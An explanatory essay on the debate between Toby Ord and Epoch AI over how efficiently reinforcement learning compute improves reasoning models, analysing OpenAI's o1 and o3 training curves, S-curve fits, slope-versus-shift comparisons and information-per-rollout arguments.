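# Do the early o1-era training curves understate what later reinforcement learning recipes can gain from compute?

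## What did the o1 and o3 training curves show, and what is disputed about them?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer system by letting it attempt tasks and strengthening whatever behaviour earns a reward. Since 2024, AI companies have used it on a growing scale to turn large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, into "reasoning models", which write out a long stretch of working before they answer. Forecasts of AI progress depend a good deal on how much these models improve with more computing power for RL, but companies often keep such measurements confidential. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published a chart for its o1 model in September 2024 and another for o1's successor, o3, in April 2025. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, concluded from these charts that RL turns extra computation into ability very inefficiently. The research group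 Epoch AI replied that the charts provide too little evidence for that conclusion, and that RL methods have probably improved since.

### From base model to reasoning model

Developers build a reasoning model in stages. The first is pre-training, in which a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of mostly human-written text. The resulting base model contains a lot of knowledge but has had little training in working through hard problems.

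RL training comes next. The developer gives the model problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths questions with known numerical answers or programming exercises with tests. The model makes many complete attempts, called rollouts. The checker scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make the kind of reasoning that succeeded more likely and the kind that failed less likely. The updated model then makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats. Nobody has to write out the correct reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced o1, the model learned in this way to correct its own mistakes, break tricky steps into simpler ones and change approach when stuck. A run's recipe is everything that defines it apart from its size: the algorithm, the tasks and their order, the reward, and the limits on length.

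RL compute is the computation used in this stage, both to generate rollouts and to update the model. The developer pays for it once. Inference compute is what the finished model uses to answer a question. It grows with the length of the model's reasoning, and someone pays for it with every question.

The two are hard to separate in practice, because RL teaches a model to make good use of a long chain of thought, the written working that precedes the answer. In early October 2025 Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, tried to separate them for Claude Sonnet 3.7, the first reasoning model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. He compared it with an earlier Sonnet that he took to be its base model. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, the reasoning model scored 34 percentage points higher. With an equal number of tokens its advantage was only 6 points,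 and the other 28 came with chains of thought up to 30 times as long. On two more benchmarks, longer reasoning accounted for 63% and 92% of the gain. This comparison covers the step from no reasoning training to some, but doesn't show what a further tenfold increase in RL compute would add. For that, Ord turned to OpenAI's charts.

### Scores on a logarithmic axis

Those charts plot score against compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis, where each equal step to the right multiplies compute by ten. A straight line means that every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. If the slope is 15 points per tenfold increase, going from 100 units of compute to 1,000 adds 15 points for 900 extra units, and the next 15 points require another 9,000.

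Ord warned about this format in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (January 2025). In familiar charts such as those of Moore's law, the vertical axis is logarithmic and a straight line means exponential progress, but when the horizontal axis is logarithmic, a straight line means that steady progress takes exponentially more compute. The line also can't stay straight forever, since no model scores below 0% or above 100%. Over a wide enough range, the points form an S-curve, which is usually nearly straight from about 20% to about 80%.

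### The two charts

The o1 chart has two panels showing the model's accuracy, with one attempt per question, on AIME, a 15-question exam for top US high-school math students. The left panel plots accuracy against training compute and the right panel against inference compute. In both, the points rise in a roughly straight line. OpenAI concluded only that performance "smoothly improves" with both kinds of compute. The finished o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 exams, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model trained without this kind of reinforcement learning. A later OpenAI paper on programming contests, *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), also reported that more of either kind of compute consistently helped.

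The o3 chart, shown in the April 2025 launch video, plots AIME score against training compute, covering three orders of magnitude for o1 and one more for o3. The presenters did not explain the compute axis, but Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* gives a good reason to think it measures only RL compute. The earliest version of o1 on the chart scores about 25% with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. A model trained with that little compute in total, including pre-training, would solve almost no AIME problems.

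OpenAI left absolute compute amounts off the axes of the o1 chart. Each line also has only a few points, so any slope an outsider reads from it is approximate.

The o3 chart also may not isolate the effect of RL training compute. In the launch post, *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini*, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had pushed "an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning". If o3 also used more inference compute than o1 on the test, some of its gain came from that, and RL alone contributed less than the chart suggests. The recipe may also have improved between the two models, which would make the slope steeper than additional RL compute alone would.

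### Ord's reading

Later in October 2025, Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* compared the slopes. The table gives his readings of the charts and the points per tenfold increase calculated from them.

| Line on the chart | Increase in compute | AIME score | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, inference compute | 100x | about 20% to 80% | 30 |
| o1, RL compute | 100x | about 33% to 66% | 16.5 |
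| o1 and o3, RL compute | 10,000x | about 26% to 88% | 15.5 |

The RL lines are about half as steep as the inference line. Because the compute axis is logarithmic, RL compute must grow by twice as many orders of magnitude to produce the same gain. Ord's rule of thumb is therefore that matching 100x more inference compute takes 10,000x more RL compute. A 10x increase in RL compute gives about the same gain as a 3x increase in inference compute.

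The 10,000 is a round number. The o1 slope of 16.5 points per tenfold increase in compute implies that going from 20% to 80% takes about 4,300x more RL compute, and the o3 chart implies about 7,400x. Small errors in reading the slope cause large errors in these multipliers. Still, all three figures are far above 100, and the S-curve does not account for the gap. The o1 RL line covers the middle of the range, where an S-curve is steepest, so if anything the comparison favours RL.

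Ord looked for confirmation in charts of OpenAI models' performance against the number of tokens they use. o3 matches o1 with about a third of the tokens, as the rule predicts for a model with 10x more RL compute. GPT-5, the next major model, matches o3 with about a third of the tokens on a software engineering benchmark and a science benchmark. This second match is weaker support than it looks because OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-5's RL compute, and Ord supposes another tenfold increase because the pattern would then fit. Released models also differ in more than their RL compute, as Ord had pointed out a few weeks earlier.

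He had no training curves from other companies, but he argued that none of them can be getting notably better returns because their models perform about as well as OpenAI's. Similar scores are weak evidence of similar returns, though, because nobody outside the companies knows how much RL compute each one used.

### Why cheap scaling would end

Ord argues that reasoning models improved so fast despite these poor returns because RL started from almost no compute. Suppose RL compute equals 1% of pre-training compute, so total training compute is 1.01 times the pre-training amount. Ten times more RL raises the total to 1.1 times that amount, an increase of about 9%. That is a small increase if it yields the same improvement as tripling the length of every answer the model will ever give. Another tenfold increase makes RL as large as pre-training and raises the total to 2. Scaling RL further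 takes much more compute. The next tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11, or 5.5 times as much, and each one after that multiplies the total by nearly ten.

Ord thought xAI had reached this point with Grok 4 in July 2025, because a chart in its launch video showed about as much compute going to RL as to pre-training. He thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind. He estimated that the industry had already increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training, and that a second millionfold increase would multiply that cost by a million.

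A millionfold increase is also what Ord estimates RL would need to deliver a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Each such jump took about 100x more pre-training, which two earlier studies equate with roughly 1,000x more inference compute. He then doubles the orders of magnitude to get 1,000,000x for RL. This is the least reliable number in the essay, because it combines two rough conversions and extends both far beyond the range of the charts, but the cost argument doesn't depend on it. Ord also connects the shallow slope with how little information RL extracts from each unit of compute, but the case above rests on the charts and doesn't need that explanation.

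Ord's starting share of 1% is only an illustration, and the true share for o1 is unknown. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with similar scores and better documentation, spent about 20% as much on RL as on pre-training, by an estimate that Epoch AI cites. If o1 was similar, the period when RL added little to the total cost of training was shorter than in Ord's example. Epoch AI had also predicted that once RL caught up, growth in RL compute would slow to the pace of total training compute, about 4x a year. The two sides therefore largely agree about the cost of scaling RL but disagree about how much it improves the models.

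*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a preprint version of Ord's essay with text dating from November 2025, keeps the argument and its main numbers. It adds a version of the o1 chart with relative compute figures on the axes, which confirm that each panel spans a factor of 100. This helps Ord's argument because a slope depends only on ratios, so the missing absolute amounts do not affect it. He is also slightly more optimistic about RL in the preprint. In October he expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning ability from a further 10x of RL compute, but he now allows "another jump or two" from 10x or 100x. He also changed "may have lost" to "may be losing" in a sentence about the field's ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. He had already conceded, in the comments on the LessWrong copy, *How well does RL scale*, that the original sentence came across more strongly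 than he intended.

By February 2026, Ord's forecast was milder still. In a question-and-answer session, *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), he estimated that RL compute could grow about 10x before it matched pre-training, and perhaps another 10x beyond that. He expected appreciable slowing from 2027 rather than in 2026, and acknowledged that research and engineering could still improve the outlook.

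### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), published the same month, concedes several of Ord's points. It agrees that where a model can already solve a task by thinking longer, using compute for longer thinking often seems more efficient than using it for more RL. In a footnote, it adds that the returns to inference may be even better than Ord estimates, because he mostly leaves out methods such as sampling many answers and keeping the best. It also accepts that RL makes new tasks possible largely by making longer outputs productive, which leaves users with a large inference bill for those tasks. It finds Ord's cross-checks between o1, o3 and GPT-5 broadly consistent with his slope.

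One of its objections is that these inference costs may not last. Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by very roughly 5–10x a year, as models get smaller, reason more concisely and run on better chips. This affects the economics of reasoning models but not the returns to RL compute, so the RL line could stay as shallow as Ord found it even if inference became very cheap.

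Epoch AI questions the slope itself, first because the data are thin and second because the slope depends on the recipe. Its example is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), a study of RL runs on much smaller budgets. By Epoch AI's reading, an improved recipe in that study had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm. Doubling the slope of the o1 line would eliminate its gap with inference. But Epoch AI does not treat the study's results as directly comparable to o1's, given the difference in scale, and offers the example only to show how much the choice of algorithm can matter. A better recipe would change Ord's exponent only if it made the line steeper, not if it merely moved the line sideways by saving a constant factor of compute.

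Epoch AI also doubts that OpenAI tried very hard to make RL efficient for o1 and o3, because RL was a small part of their training cost and the returns were good enough anyway. It thinks that better algorithms, and especially better and more varied tasks, have since "likely improved the slope". Much of the recent work has extended RL beyond mathematics and programming, which a curve of AIME scores would not capture. Epoch AI therefore suggests taking the 10,000x figure "with a grain of salt". This argument is an inference from incentives, and the reply includes no later OpenAI training curve to support it. Ord also relies on the low cost of early RL, but he takes it as the reason that the easy gains will run out.

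That leaves two hypotheses about the early curves. The training recipe may have been immature, in which case better algorithms, tasks and curricula (rules for choosing what to train on at each stage) should raise scores by more points per tenfold increase in RL compute than they rose for o1 and o3. Or the inefficiency may be a lasting feature of RL, in which case better recipes will reach each score with somewhat less compute, but the same gain will still take about twice as many orders of magnitude of RL compute as of inference compute.

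## What would count as better returns from a later recipe?

A later recipe could beat o1's in several ways. It could shift the whole curve to the left, for example by reaching every score with a tenth of the compute. It could have a steeper slope, gaining more points from each tenfold increase in compute. Or it could have a higher ceiling, leveling off at a higher score when compute is practically unlimited. A shift of any size would not change Ord's 10,000x figure, but the debate often conflates the three. In one paragraph of its reply, Epoch AI writes that algorithmic progress "can shift" an RL curve, then gives a doubled slope as its example.

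### The S-curve

Several recent studies fit RL results with a formula from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

- R(C) is the score after an amount C of RL compute. In that study it is the pass rate, the share of rollouts that succeed, on problems kept out of training.
- R0 is the score before RL begins.
- A is the ceiling, the score that the curve approaches as compute grows without limit.
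- Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of the total gain from R0 to A.
- B is a positive exponent that sets how abruptly the curve climbs.

The fraction s = 1 / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B) is the share of the total gain made so far. It is close to 0 with very little compute, equals one half when C = Cmid, and approaches 1 when C is much larger. Far beyond the midpoint, each tenfold increase in compute divides the remaining distance to the ceiling by about 10^B.

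Pre-training researchers usually fit a power law, which captures the final levelling off but not the slow start. A power law fitted to the first half of the RL study's longest run gave a ceiling of 100%, although the run was levelling off near 65%. The S-curve, fitted to the same data, gave 64.5%.

### Where the slope comes from

On a logarithmic axis, the horizontal position is x = log10(C), and the slope is the change in R for each unit of x. Write u for (Cmid/C)^B. Increasing x changes u at the rate −B × ln(10) × u, and since s = 1/(1 + u), s rises at the rate B × ln(10) × u/(1 + u)², which equals B × ln(10) × s × (1 − s). Multiplying by the total gain gives the slope anywhere on the curve:

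slope = (A − R0) × B × ln(10) × s × (1 − s)

The product s × (1 − s) is largest at the midpoint, where it is one quarter. There the formula becomes:

slope at the midpoint = (A − R0) × B × ln(10) / 4

That is about 0.58 × (A − R0) × B per tenfold increase in compute. Raising either A or B makes the curve steeper. Cmid does not affect the slope, because it enters the original formula only through the ratio Cmid/C. Dividing Cmid by ten therefore has the same effect as multiplying compute by ten, so the new recipe needs only 100 units of compute to reach the score the old one reached with 1,000.

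The next table changes one quantity at a time in an invented recipe that starts at 20%.

| Invented recipe | Ceiling | B | Cmid | Midpoint slope (points per tenfold increase) | Compute multiple to go from 10% to 90% of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 1 | 1,000 | 23 | 81x |
| Smaller Cmid | 60% | 1 | 100 | 23 | 81x |
| Larger exponent | 60% | 1.5 | 1,000 | 34.5 | 19x |
| Higher ceiling | 80% | 1 | 1,000 | 34.5 | 81x |

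The last two recipes have the same midpoint slope for different reasons. The larger exponent produces the same 40-point gain over fewer orders of magnitude of compute and leaves the ceiling unchanged. The higher ceiling increases the gain to 60 points over as many orders of magnitude as before. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore warn in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* against inferring the slope from B alone.

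If Cmid is unchanged, a larger exponent B means lower scores before the midpoint and higher ones after it. Similarly, in the study that introduced the formula, allowing longer answers slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, the score at which training would level off. In either case, someone relying on a short test could easily pick the wrong recipe. The study also treats both B and Cmid as measures of efficiency, so a claim that a change "improves efficiency" could mean a steeper slope or a shift in the midpoint.

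### The straight middle of the curve

Many RL runs end before the curve begins to flatten. Researchers then often use a simpler, log-linear form:

R(C) ≈ Rref + S × log10(C/Cref)

Here Rref is the score at some reference amount of compute, Cref, and S is the slope. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) derive this formula in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* as a first-order approximation to the S-curve. They needed it because most of their runs, which trained small models on chess puzzles, were too short to show a ceiling.

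The approximation works because the slope changes slowly near the midpoint. When the model has made 30% or 70% of its total gain, the slope is 84% of its maximum. At 20% or 80% it is 64%, and at 10% or 90% only 36%. When Cheng and colleagues fitted both forms to their own RL runs, the two curves were often nearly indistinguishable over the fitted range. They separate only beyond that range, where one bends while the other keeps rising.

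A straight row of points gives a usable slope but barely constrains the ceiling A or the exponent B separately. On one benchmark, the ceiling in Cheng and colleagues' fit hit the 100% limit they had imposed. The o1 chart has the same problem, although o3's score of about 88% on AIME supplies one constraint. If a single S-curve describes both models, its ceiling lies between 88% and 100%, and raising it from 88% to 100% would steepen the curve by less than a fifth. Doubling the slope on AIME would therefore take a larger exponent.

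### A worked example from o1

At o1's rate of 16.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, going from 20% to 80% takes about 3.6 orders of magnitude. At 15 points it takes 4, which is Ord's 10,000x. The straight line slightly understates the compute needed, because an S-curve flattens towards both ends. If the S-curve runs from 0% to 100% and passes through o1's two readings, 33% and then 66% at 100 times the compute, the same gain takes about 11,000x, which is close to Ord's figure.

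One possible successor reaches any given score with a tenth of the compute the old recipe needs. Another starts at the same score as the old recipe but gains twice as many points for each tenfold increase in compute. In the table, the old recipe gains 15 points per tenfold increase, and one unit of RL compute is the amount with which it scores 20%.

| RL compute | Old recipe | Ten times cheaper | Twice the slope |
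|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 35% | 20% |
| 10 | 35% | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 65% | 80% | flattening |
| 10,000 | 80% | flattening | flattening |

The more efficient recipe adds 15 points at every budget in the straight part of the curve, or about 16 on the steeper reading of o1's line. But the next tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points as before, and getting from 20% to 80% still takes 10,000 times as much compute. With the steeper recipe, the same climb takes 100 times as much, as it did with o1's inference compute. The two recipes score the same at 10 units, so a developer who tested them only at that budget could not tell them apart.

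This difference matters most for Ord's argument about cost. If RL compute grows 4x a year, the pace Epoch AI predicted for after RL caught up with pre-training, a tenfold saving is a large one-off benefit, equal to about 20 months of growth. Doubling the slope doubles the gain from every later increase in compute, at least until the scores approach the ceiling.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

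The S-curve describes one base model trained on one set of tasks. If a company replaces the base model as well as the recipe, R0, A and B may all change, and a steeper curve may be partly due to pre-training. A controlled comparison of two recipes starts both from the same base model.

The benchmark has to stay the same too. When a benchmark's questions are similarly difficult, scores rise sharply once a model is good enough to answer them. When difficulty varies more, the same improvement in the model raises scores more gradually. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give each benchmark its own steepness for this reason. In one of Cheng and colleagues' runs, a tenfold increase in GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) raised the score by about 22 points on the 2024 AIME but only 11 on the 2025 exam. They report gains per unit of natural logarithm, and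 multiplying by 2.3 converts these to points per tenfold increase. Comparing the 22 points with o1's 16 would tell us very little, since the base models and test conditions differ. The limit on thinking time at the test also needs to match, or gains from extra inference compute will be mistaken for gains from better RL.

A recipe's position on the curve is easier to overlook. Once a recipe has made 90% of its possible gain, its curve is about a third as steep as it was at the midpoint, even though the recipe is the same. Shen and colleagues saw this on their easiest chess puzzles, where the stronger models were close to saturation and had misleadingly small slopes, so they used harder puzzles for their main analysis. For an exam like AIME, this means comparing recipes over the same middle range of scores and ignoring the last few points below 100%.

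The slope also depends on the unit of compute. When Cheng and colleagues plotted the run with the 22-point slope against training steps, the number of times the algorithm updates the model, the slope rose to about 31 points. The model's answers had grown longer during training, so later steps took more GPU-hours than earlier ones, and a tenfold increase in steps meant more than a tenfold increase in GPU-hours. GPU-hours are an imperfect measure too, because they also reflect how well the engineers keep the chips busy. Shen and colleagues instead count arithmetic operations, which isolates the algorithm better but leaves out savings that would lower a developer's bill. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) fits the same S-curve to the share of training problems solved so far, with the number of model outputs as its unit. Any of these units can work within a study, but slopes measured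 in different units can't be compared directly.

Even a carefully matched comparison leaves some noise. The study behind the S-curve repeated one recipe three times and set an error margin of about 2 percentage points for the ceiling. Because a slightly higher ceiling (A) can offset a lower exponent (B) in the fit, the study compares exponents only between recipes whose ceilings agree within that margin, after refitting them with a common ceiling. The self-play study similarly uses fitted ceilings to supplement long runs, not to replace them.

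### How repeated shifts can look like a steeper slope

Companies rarely publish matched comparisons. Outsiders usually see a series of models, each with more compute and a newer recipe than the last. Plotting the performance of these models against compute can give a steep line even if the curve for each recipe is shallow.

Suppose each new model uses ten times the RL compute of its predecessor and a recipe that needs a tenth of the compute to reach the same score. If every recipe gains 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, the extra compute adds 15 points and the more efficient recipe adds another 15. A line through the released models then rises 30 points per tenfold increase in compute, twice the slope of any single recipe. A company that kept its recipe fixed and used ten times the compute would gain only 15 points.

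Any improvement in the recipe between o1 and o3 would have had this effect on the o3 chart. If o3's recipe needed a third of the compute for the same score, the underlying slope would be just under 14 points rather than 15.5. RL would then look slightly worse than Ord estimated.

Ho and colleagues faced the same problem when they estimated how fast AI training as a whole becomes more efficient. They modelled capability as k × log(compute) + b, where a rise in b is a shift and a rise in k is a steeper slope. Because compute and algorithms tend to improve together, Ho and colleagues estimated k only within families of Meta's Llama models that shared a recipe. Their central estimate was that the compute needed for a given capability falls about 6x a year, but estimates across families ranged from 1x to 50x. They assumed k stays constant over time and acknowledged they lacked the data to test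 whether algorithmic progress changes it. If the split between shift and slope is this uncertain for models with published training compute, outsiders can hardly estimate it for OpenAI's models.

A better test is to measure the compute saving at more than one score. A constant saving indicates that the curve has shifted, while a saving that grows with the score indicates a steeper slope. In the worked example, the recipe with the shifted curve needs a tenth of the old recipe's compute to reach either 50% or 80%. The recipe with the steeper curve needs a tenth at 50% and a hundredth at 80%.

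*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of test to pre-training and found both patterns. Most of the changes it tested each reduced the compute needed by less than 2x, and the savings barely varied with scale. The exception was replacing LSTMs, an older type of neural network, with the transformers that language models use now. Transformers needed about 8x less compute to reach an easy target and 29x less to reach a harder one. Most of the changes only shifted the scaling curve, but the transformer result is a precedent for a better algorithm steepening it. The models were small, and the experiments did not involve RL.

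### Which findings would favour each hypothesis

Estimates of o1's slope are rough, so a later recipe that gained 18 points per tenfold increase in compute in a matched comparison would barely support the immature-recipe hypothesis, but a gain of 30 would be hard to dismiss. A compute saving that grew with the target score would also support the hypothesis, as would a higher ceiling on benchmarks where the older recipe had begun to level off, because no amount of extra compute would have taken the older recipe that high.

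If the inefficiency is lasting, better recipes should produce roughly parallel lines. The compute savings could still be very large, and repeated savings could keep models improving quickly for years. Ord would still be right about how much compute alone can improve models, and Epoch AI would be right that the early charts are a poor guide to the pace of progress.

Ord's factor of two in the exponent also depends on the slope of the inference line. A change that steepened the RL and inference lines equally would raise the returns to RL compute without changing his exchange rate between the two. Refuting that part of his case requires measuring both slopes on the same benchmark and finding that the RL slope has moved closer to the inference slope.

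## Is reinforcement learning inefficient by its nature?

In his October essay, Ord linked the shallow slope of the o1 and o3 charts to how little information RL gives a model to learn from. If that link holds, the slope comes from how RL works, and a better recipe can do little to steepen it. Ord had made the information argument a month earlier in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also published.

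### One bit per rollout

In pre-training, a model learns something from every token it predicts, which Ord measures in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, which is the most a model can learn from one token. Once the model knows how common each token is, the maximum falls to about 11 bits. Later the model can predict the next token fairly well from context, and Ord estimates that it gains about 3 bits per token for most of pre-training. As a check, he notes that GPT-4 was trained on about 10 trillion tokens and that its parameters can store about 30 trillion bits, which is also about 3 bits per token.

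RL gives the model far less, because a rollout thousands of tokens long ends in a single pass or fail. If the model passes with probability p, the result carries on average this many bits:

H(p) = −p log2(p) − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

Each term multiplies the chance of an outcome by how surprising that outcome is. The total peaks at one bit when p is 50% and approaches zero as success or failure becomes certain.

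Ord thinks 10,000 tokens is a reasonable guess for the length of a rollout in o1-era training. The table compares what a model can learn from that many tokens.

| Training signal | Bits from 10,000 tokens | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, at 3 bits per token | 30,000 | 3 |
| RL, pass rate 50% | 1 | 0.0001 |
| RL, pass rate 1% | 0.08 | 0.000008 |

At a 1% pass rate, a success provides 6.6 bits of information, but 99 rollouts in 100 fail, and each failure provides only about 0.015 bits. The common algorithm GRPO compares each rollout's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. With 16 attempts per problem and a 1% pass rate, about 85% of groups contain no success. This is one reason the choice of tasks matters so much in RL.

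Longer tasks widen the gap. The evaluation group METR found that o3 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people around an hour and a half, with a budget of about 16 million tokens per task, input and output combined. Ord guesses that such a task takes about a million output tokens. A pass-or-fail reward then provides at most one bit per million tokens, about 3 million times less than pre-training.

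Ord calls these figures upper limits because a model may learn less than the signal contains. A reward for partial success could carry more than one bit, although he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits. Much of what a model learns in pre-training also has little value, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

He also had to explain why RL had worked so well with so little information. His best guess was that RL teaches a narrow set of skills in depth, while pre-training improves thousands of skills that nobody targeted. He therefore expected the shift to RL to make models less general, but did not expect it to limit their depth in the areas companies train them on. This is hard to reconcile with how he used the argument a month later. Companies train reasoning models on competition maths, so by the reasoning of the September essay, a shortage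 of information should not have held back the AIME scores on OpenAI's charts.

### Why a constant handicap cannot flatten the curve

In the comments on the October essay, a reader whom Ord addressed as Jacob raised a more basic objection. Suppose RL always needs 10,000 times as much compute as pre-training to deliver the same information. If pre-training gains S points per tenfold increase in compute, RL's gain from an amount of compute C is:

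S × log10(C / 10,000) = S × log10(C) − 4S

The handicap, however large, lowers RL's score by a constant amount. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points, RL scores 60 points lower than it otherwise would on the same budget, but the next tenfold increase still adds 15. The curve would flatten only if RL's information efficiency kept falling as training continued, and fell faster than that of pre-training.

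Ord largely accepted this. He replied that he had meant to draw a qualitative connection between two large inefficiencies, and agreed that his explanation did not quite fit the shape of the data. But he kept the sentence in the November preprint, which still describes the poor scaling as fitting with RL's "extreme information inefficiency".

Jacob suggested three reasons why efficiency might fall during training, including overfitting when training problems are scarce and a rising pass rate. As the pass rate goes from 50% to 90%, the information in each rollout drops from 1 bit to 0.47, and at 99% it is 0.08. But by the same formula, rollouts become about 12 times more informative as the pass rate climbs from 1% to 50%. On a fixed set of problems, this would make the curve steeper early and flatter late, more like an S-curve than a line that is shallow throughout. Pre-training tokens also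 become less informative as a model improves, and Jacob thought it was unclear which method is affected more.

His remaining reason was that rollouts get longer, and here he thought the effect clearly counted against RL.

### How longer rollouts could halve the slope

A longer rollout costs more to generate but still ends in a single pass or fail. If rollouts keep getting longer, each bit keeps getting more expensive. Ord and Jacob worked out how much this would flatten the curve:

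1. Suppose that after n training steps, rollout length is proportional to n^k. If k = 0 the length is constant, and if k = 1 it grows linearly.
2. Every step uses the same number of rollouts, so the cost of a step is also proportional to n^k.
3. Adding up the cost of N steps gives a total compute C that is proportional to N^(k+1).
4. The number of steps that a budget pays for is therefore proportional to C^(1/(k+1)), which means that log10(N) equals log10(C)/(k+1) plus a constant.
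5. If the score rises by S points for each tenfold increase in steps, it rises by S/(k+1) points for each tenfold increase in compute.

With linear growth, 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many steps, and the slope halves. The same calculation fixes the information argument, because the number of bits is proportional to the number of rollouts and so grows only as the square root of compute.

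This could explain much of the gap Ord claimed between RL and pre-training. He equated a 100x increase in pre-training with a 1,000,000x increase in RL, which is three times as many orders of magnitude. Linear growth in rollout length accounts for a factor of two. The other factor of 1.5 comes from his rough conversion between pre-training and inference. Ord noted that if inference really scaled as well as pre-training, rollout length could account for the whole gap, though he said this relied on some large assumptions. Jacob guessed that RL would need between 1.5 and 2 times as many orders of magnitude as pre-training, and perhaps fewer if developers kept rollouts at a fixed length.

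The derivation only compares an RL curve plotted against compute with the same curve plotted against steps, so it does not directly explain why the RL line on the o1 chart is about half as steep as the inference line. It gives no reason why ten times as many steps should add as many points as ten times as much inference compute. OpenAI also has not published the rollout lengths for o1's training.

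The derivation also assumes that longer rollouts only add to training compute, which is doubtful. In Ord's comparison of two Claude Sonnet models, most of the gain came with longer chains of thought. A model whose rollouts lengthen is partly learning to use the extra inference compute that raises its score. A developer who kept rollouts from lengthening would save training compute but lose some of the improvement.

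The run by Cheng and colleagues in which answers grew longer gives a rough check on the size of the effect. Its curve was about 1.4 times as steep against training steps as against GPU-hours, which implies a k of about 0.4. Longer answers thus seem to have flattened the GPU-hours curve by a little under a third.

### Did rollouts really grow linearly?

Ord took the assumption of linear growth from a chart in the paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The chart shows the average response length of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of the model that DeepSeek trained with RL directly from the base model, without first showing it any worked solutions. The length rose steadily during training. Ord read it as rising from 500 to about 9,000 tokens over 8,000 "episodes", or roughly one extra token per episode.

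The horizontal axis actually counts training steps, each of which used 512 rollouts (16 attempts at each of 32 questions). This mistake does not affect k, because the number of rollouts per step stayed the same. The starting length matters more. Rollouts began at about 500 tokens, so their length grew by a much smaller proportion early in training than it would have under linear growth from zero. The next table uses Ord's reading of the chart, with tokens generated as a proxy for compute.

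| Tenfold increase in steps | Increase in compute | Slope divided by |
|---|---|---|
| From 80 to 800 | 17x | 1.2 |
| From 800 to 8,000 | 51x | 1.7 |
| Pure linear growth, for comparison | 100x | 2 |

Even in the run that inspired the argument, the slope would have fallen by slightly less than half, and the penalty would have been small until rollouts were several times their original length.

DeepSeek's run also gives reason to doubt that length growth is a fixed property of RL. After about 8,200 steps, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both average length and performance jumped. Length therefore depended partly on a setting the developers chose, and the extra tokens seem to have improved accuracy somewhat.

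In other runs, rollouts stopped growing. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the model, reports that responses levelled off at around 9,000 tokens in Light-R1 and around 5,000 in DAPO, far below their developers' limits of 24,000 and 16,000. *Rank-R1* (2025), which used RL to train models to rank search results, found no noticeable growth. It offers two possible explanations: the models had learned to follow instructions and reason sensibly before RL began, and ranking search results requires less reasoning than maths or coding. Once length levels off, k drops to zero, and each further tenfold increase in compute again allows nearly ten times as many steps.

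Ord's concern is more persuasive across generations of models. The first version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem, and the version released in May 2025 used about 23,000. Companies also want to train models on jobs that take people days or weeks, and rollouts of those jobs will be long even if their length stays stable within each training run. If every new generation has to learn from longer tasks, compute will keep growing faster than the number of rollouts.

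Developers can counter this by limiting rollout length. Jacob suggested such limits as a possible remedy but thought companies have less reason to use them while good training problems are scarcer than compute. If so, some of the flattening in early RL curves may have come from developers letting rollouts run long while compute was relatively plentiful.

### How much a bit is worth

The information argument also assumes that a model's ability depends on how many bits it receives. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a counterexample. Its 10,400 training steps contained about 5.3 million rollouts, so the model received at most 5.3 million bits of information about which answers were correct. That is several million times less than the 30 trillion bits in Ord's estimate for GPT-4's pre-training. Yet the model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during the run.

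*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post responding to Ord and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, tries to explain how RL can work with so little information per rollout. Most of the bits in pre-training concern the next word of some text, and few of those words matter to whether a model can solve a given problem. The single bit from an RL rollout records whether the model solved the problem, so the signal is weak but has very little noise, while in pre-training a large amount of unrelated information drowns out the useful part. The post adds that RL often produces strong gains in as few as ten steps, which would be about 5,000 bits at DeepSeek's 512 rollouts per step.

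The post's best argument compares RL with a method between RL and pre-training, in which a developer collects a model's own successful solutions and trains the model to predict them token by token. Both methods train on the model's own output, but this one's signal is thousands of times denser, so it should easily win if density were what mattered. According to the post, RL does better in practice, but the post gives no measurements and describes its reasoning as speculative.

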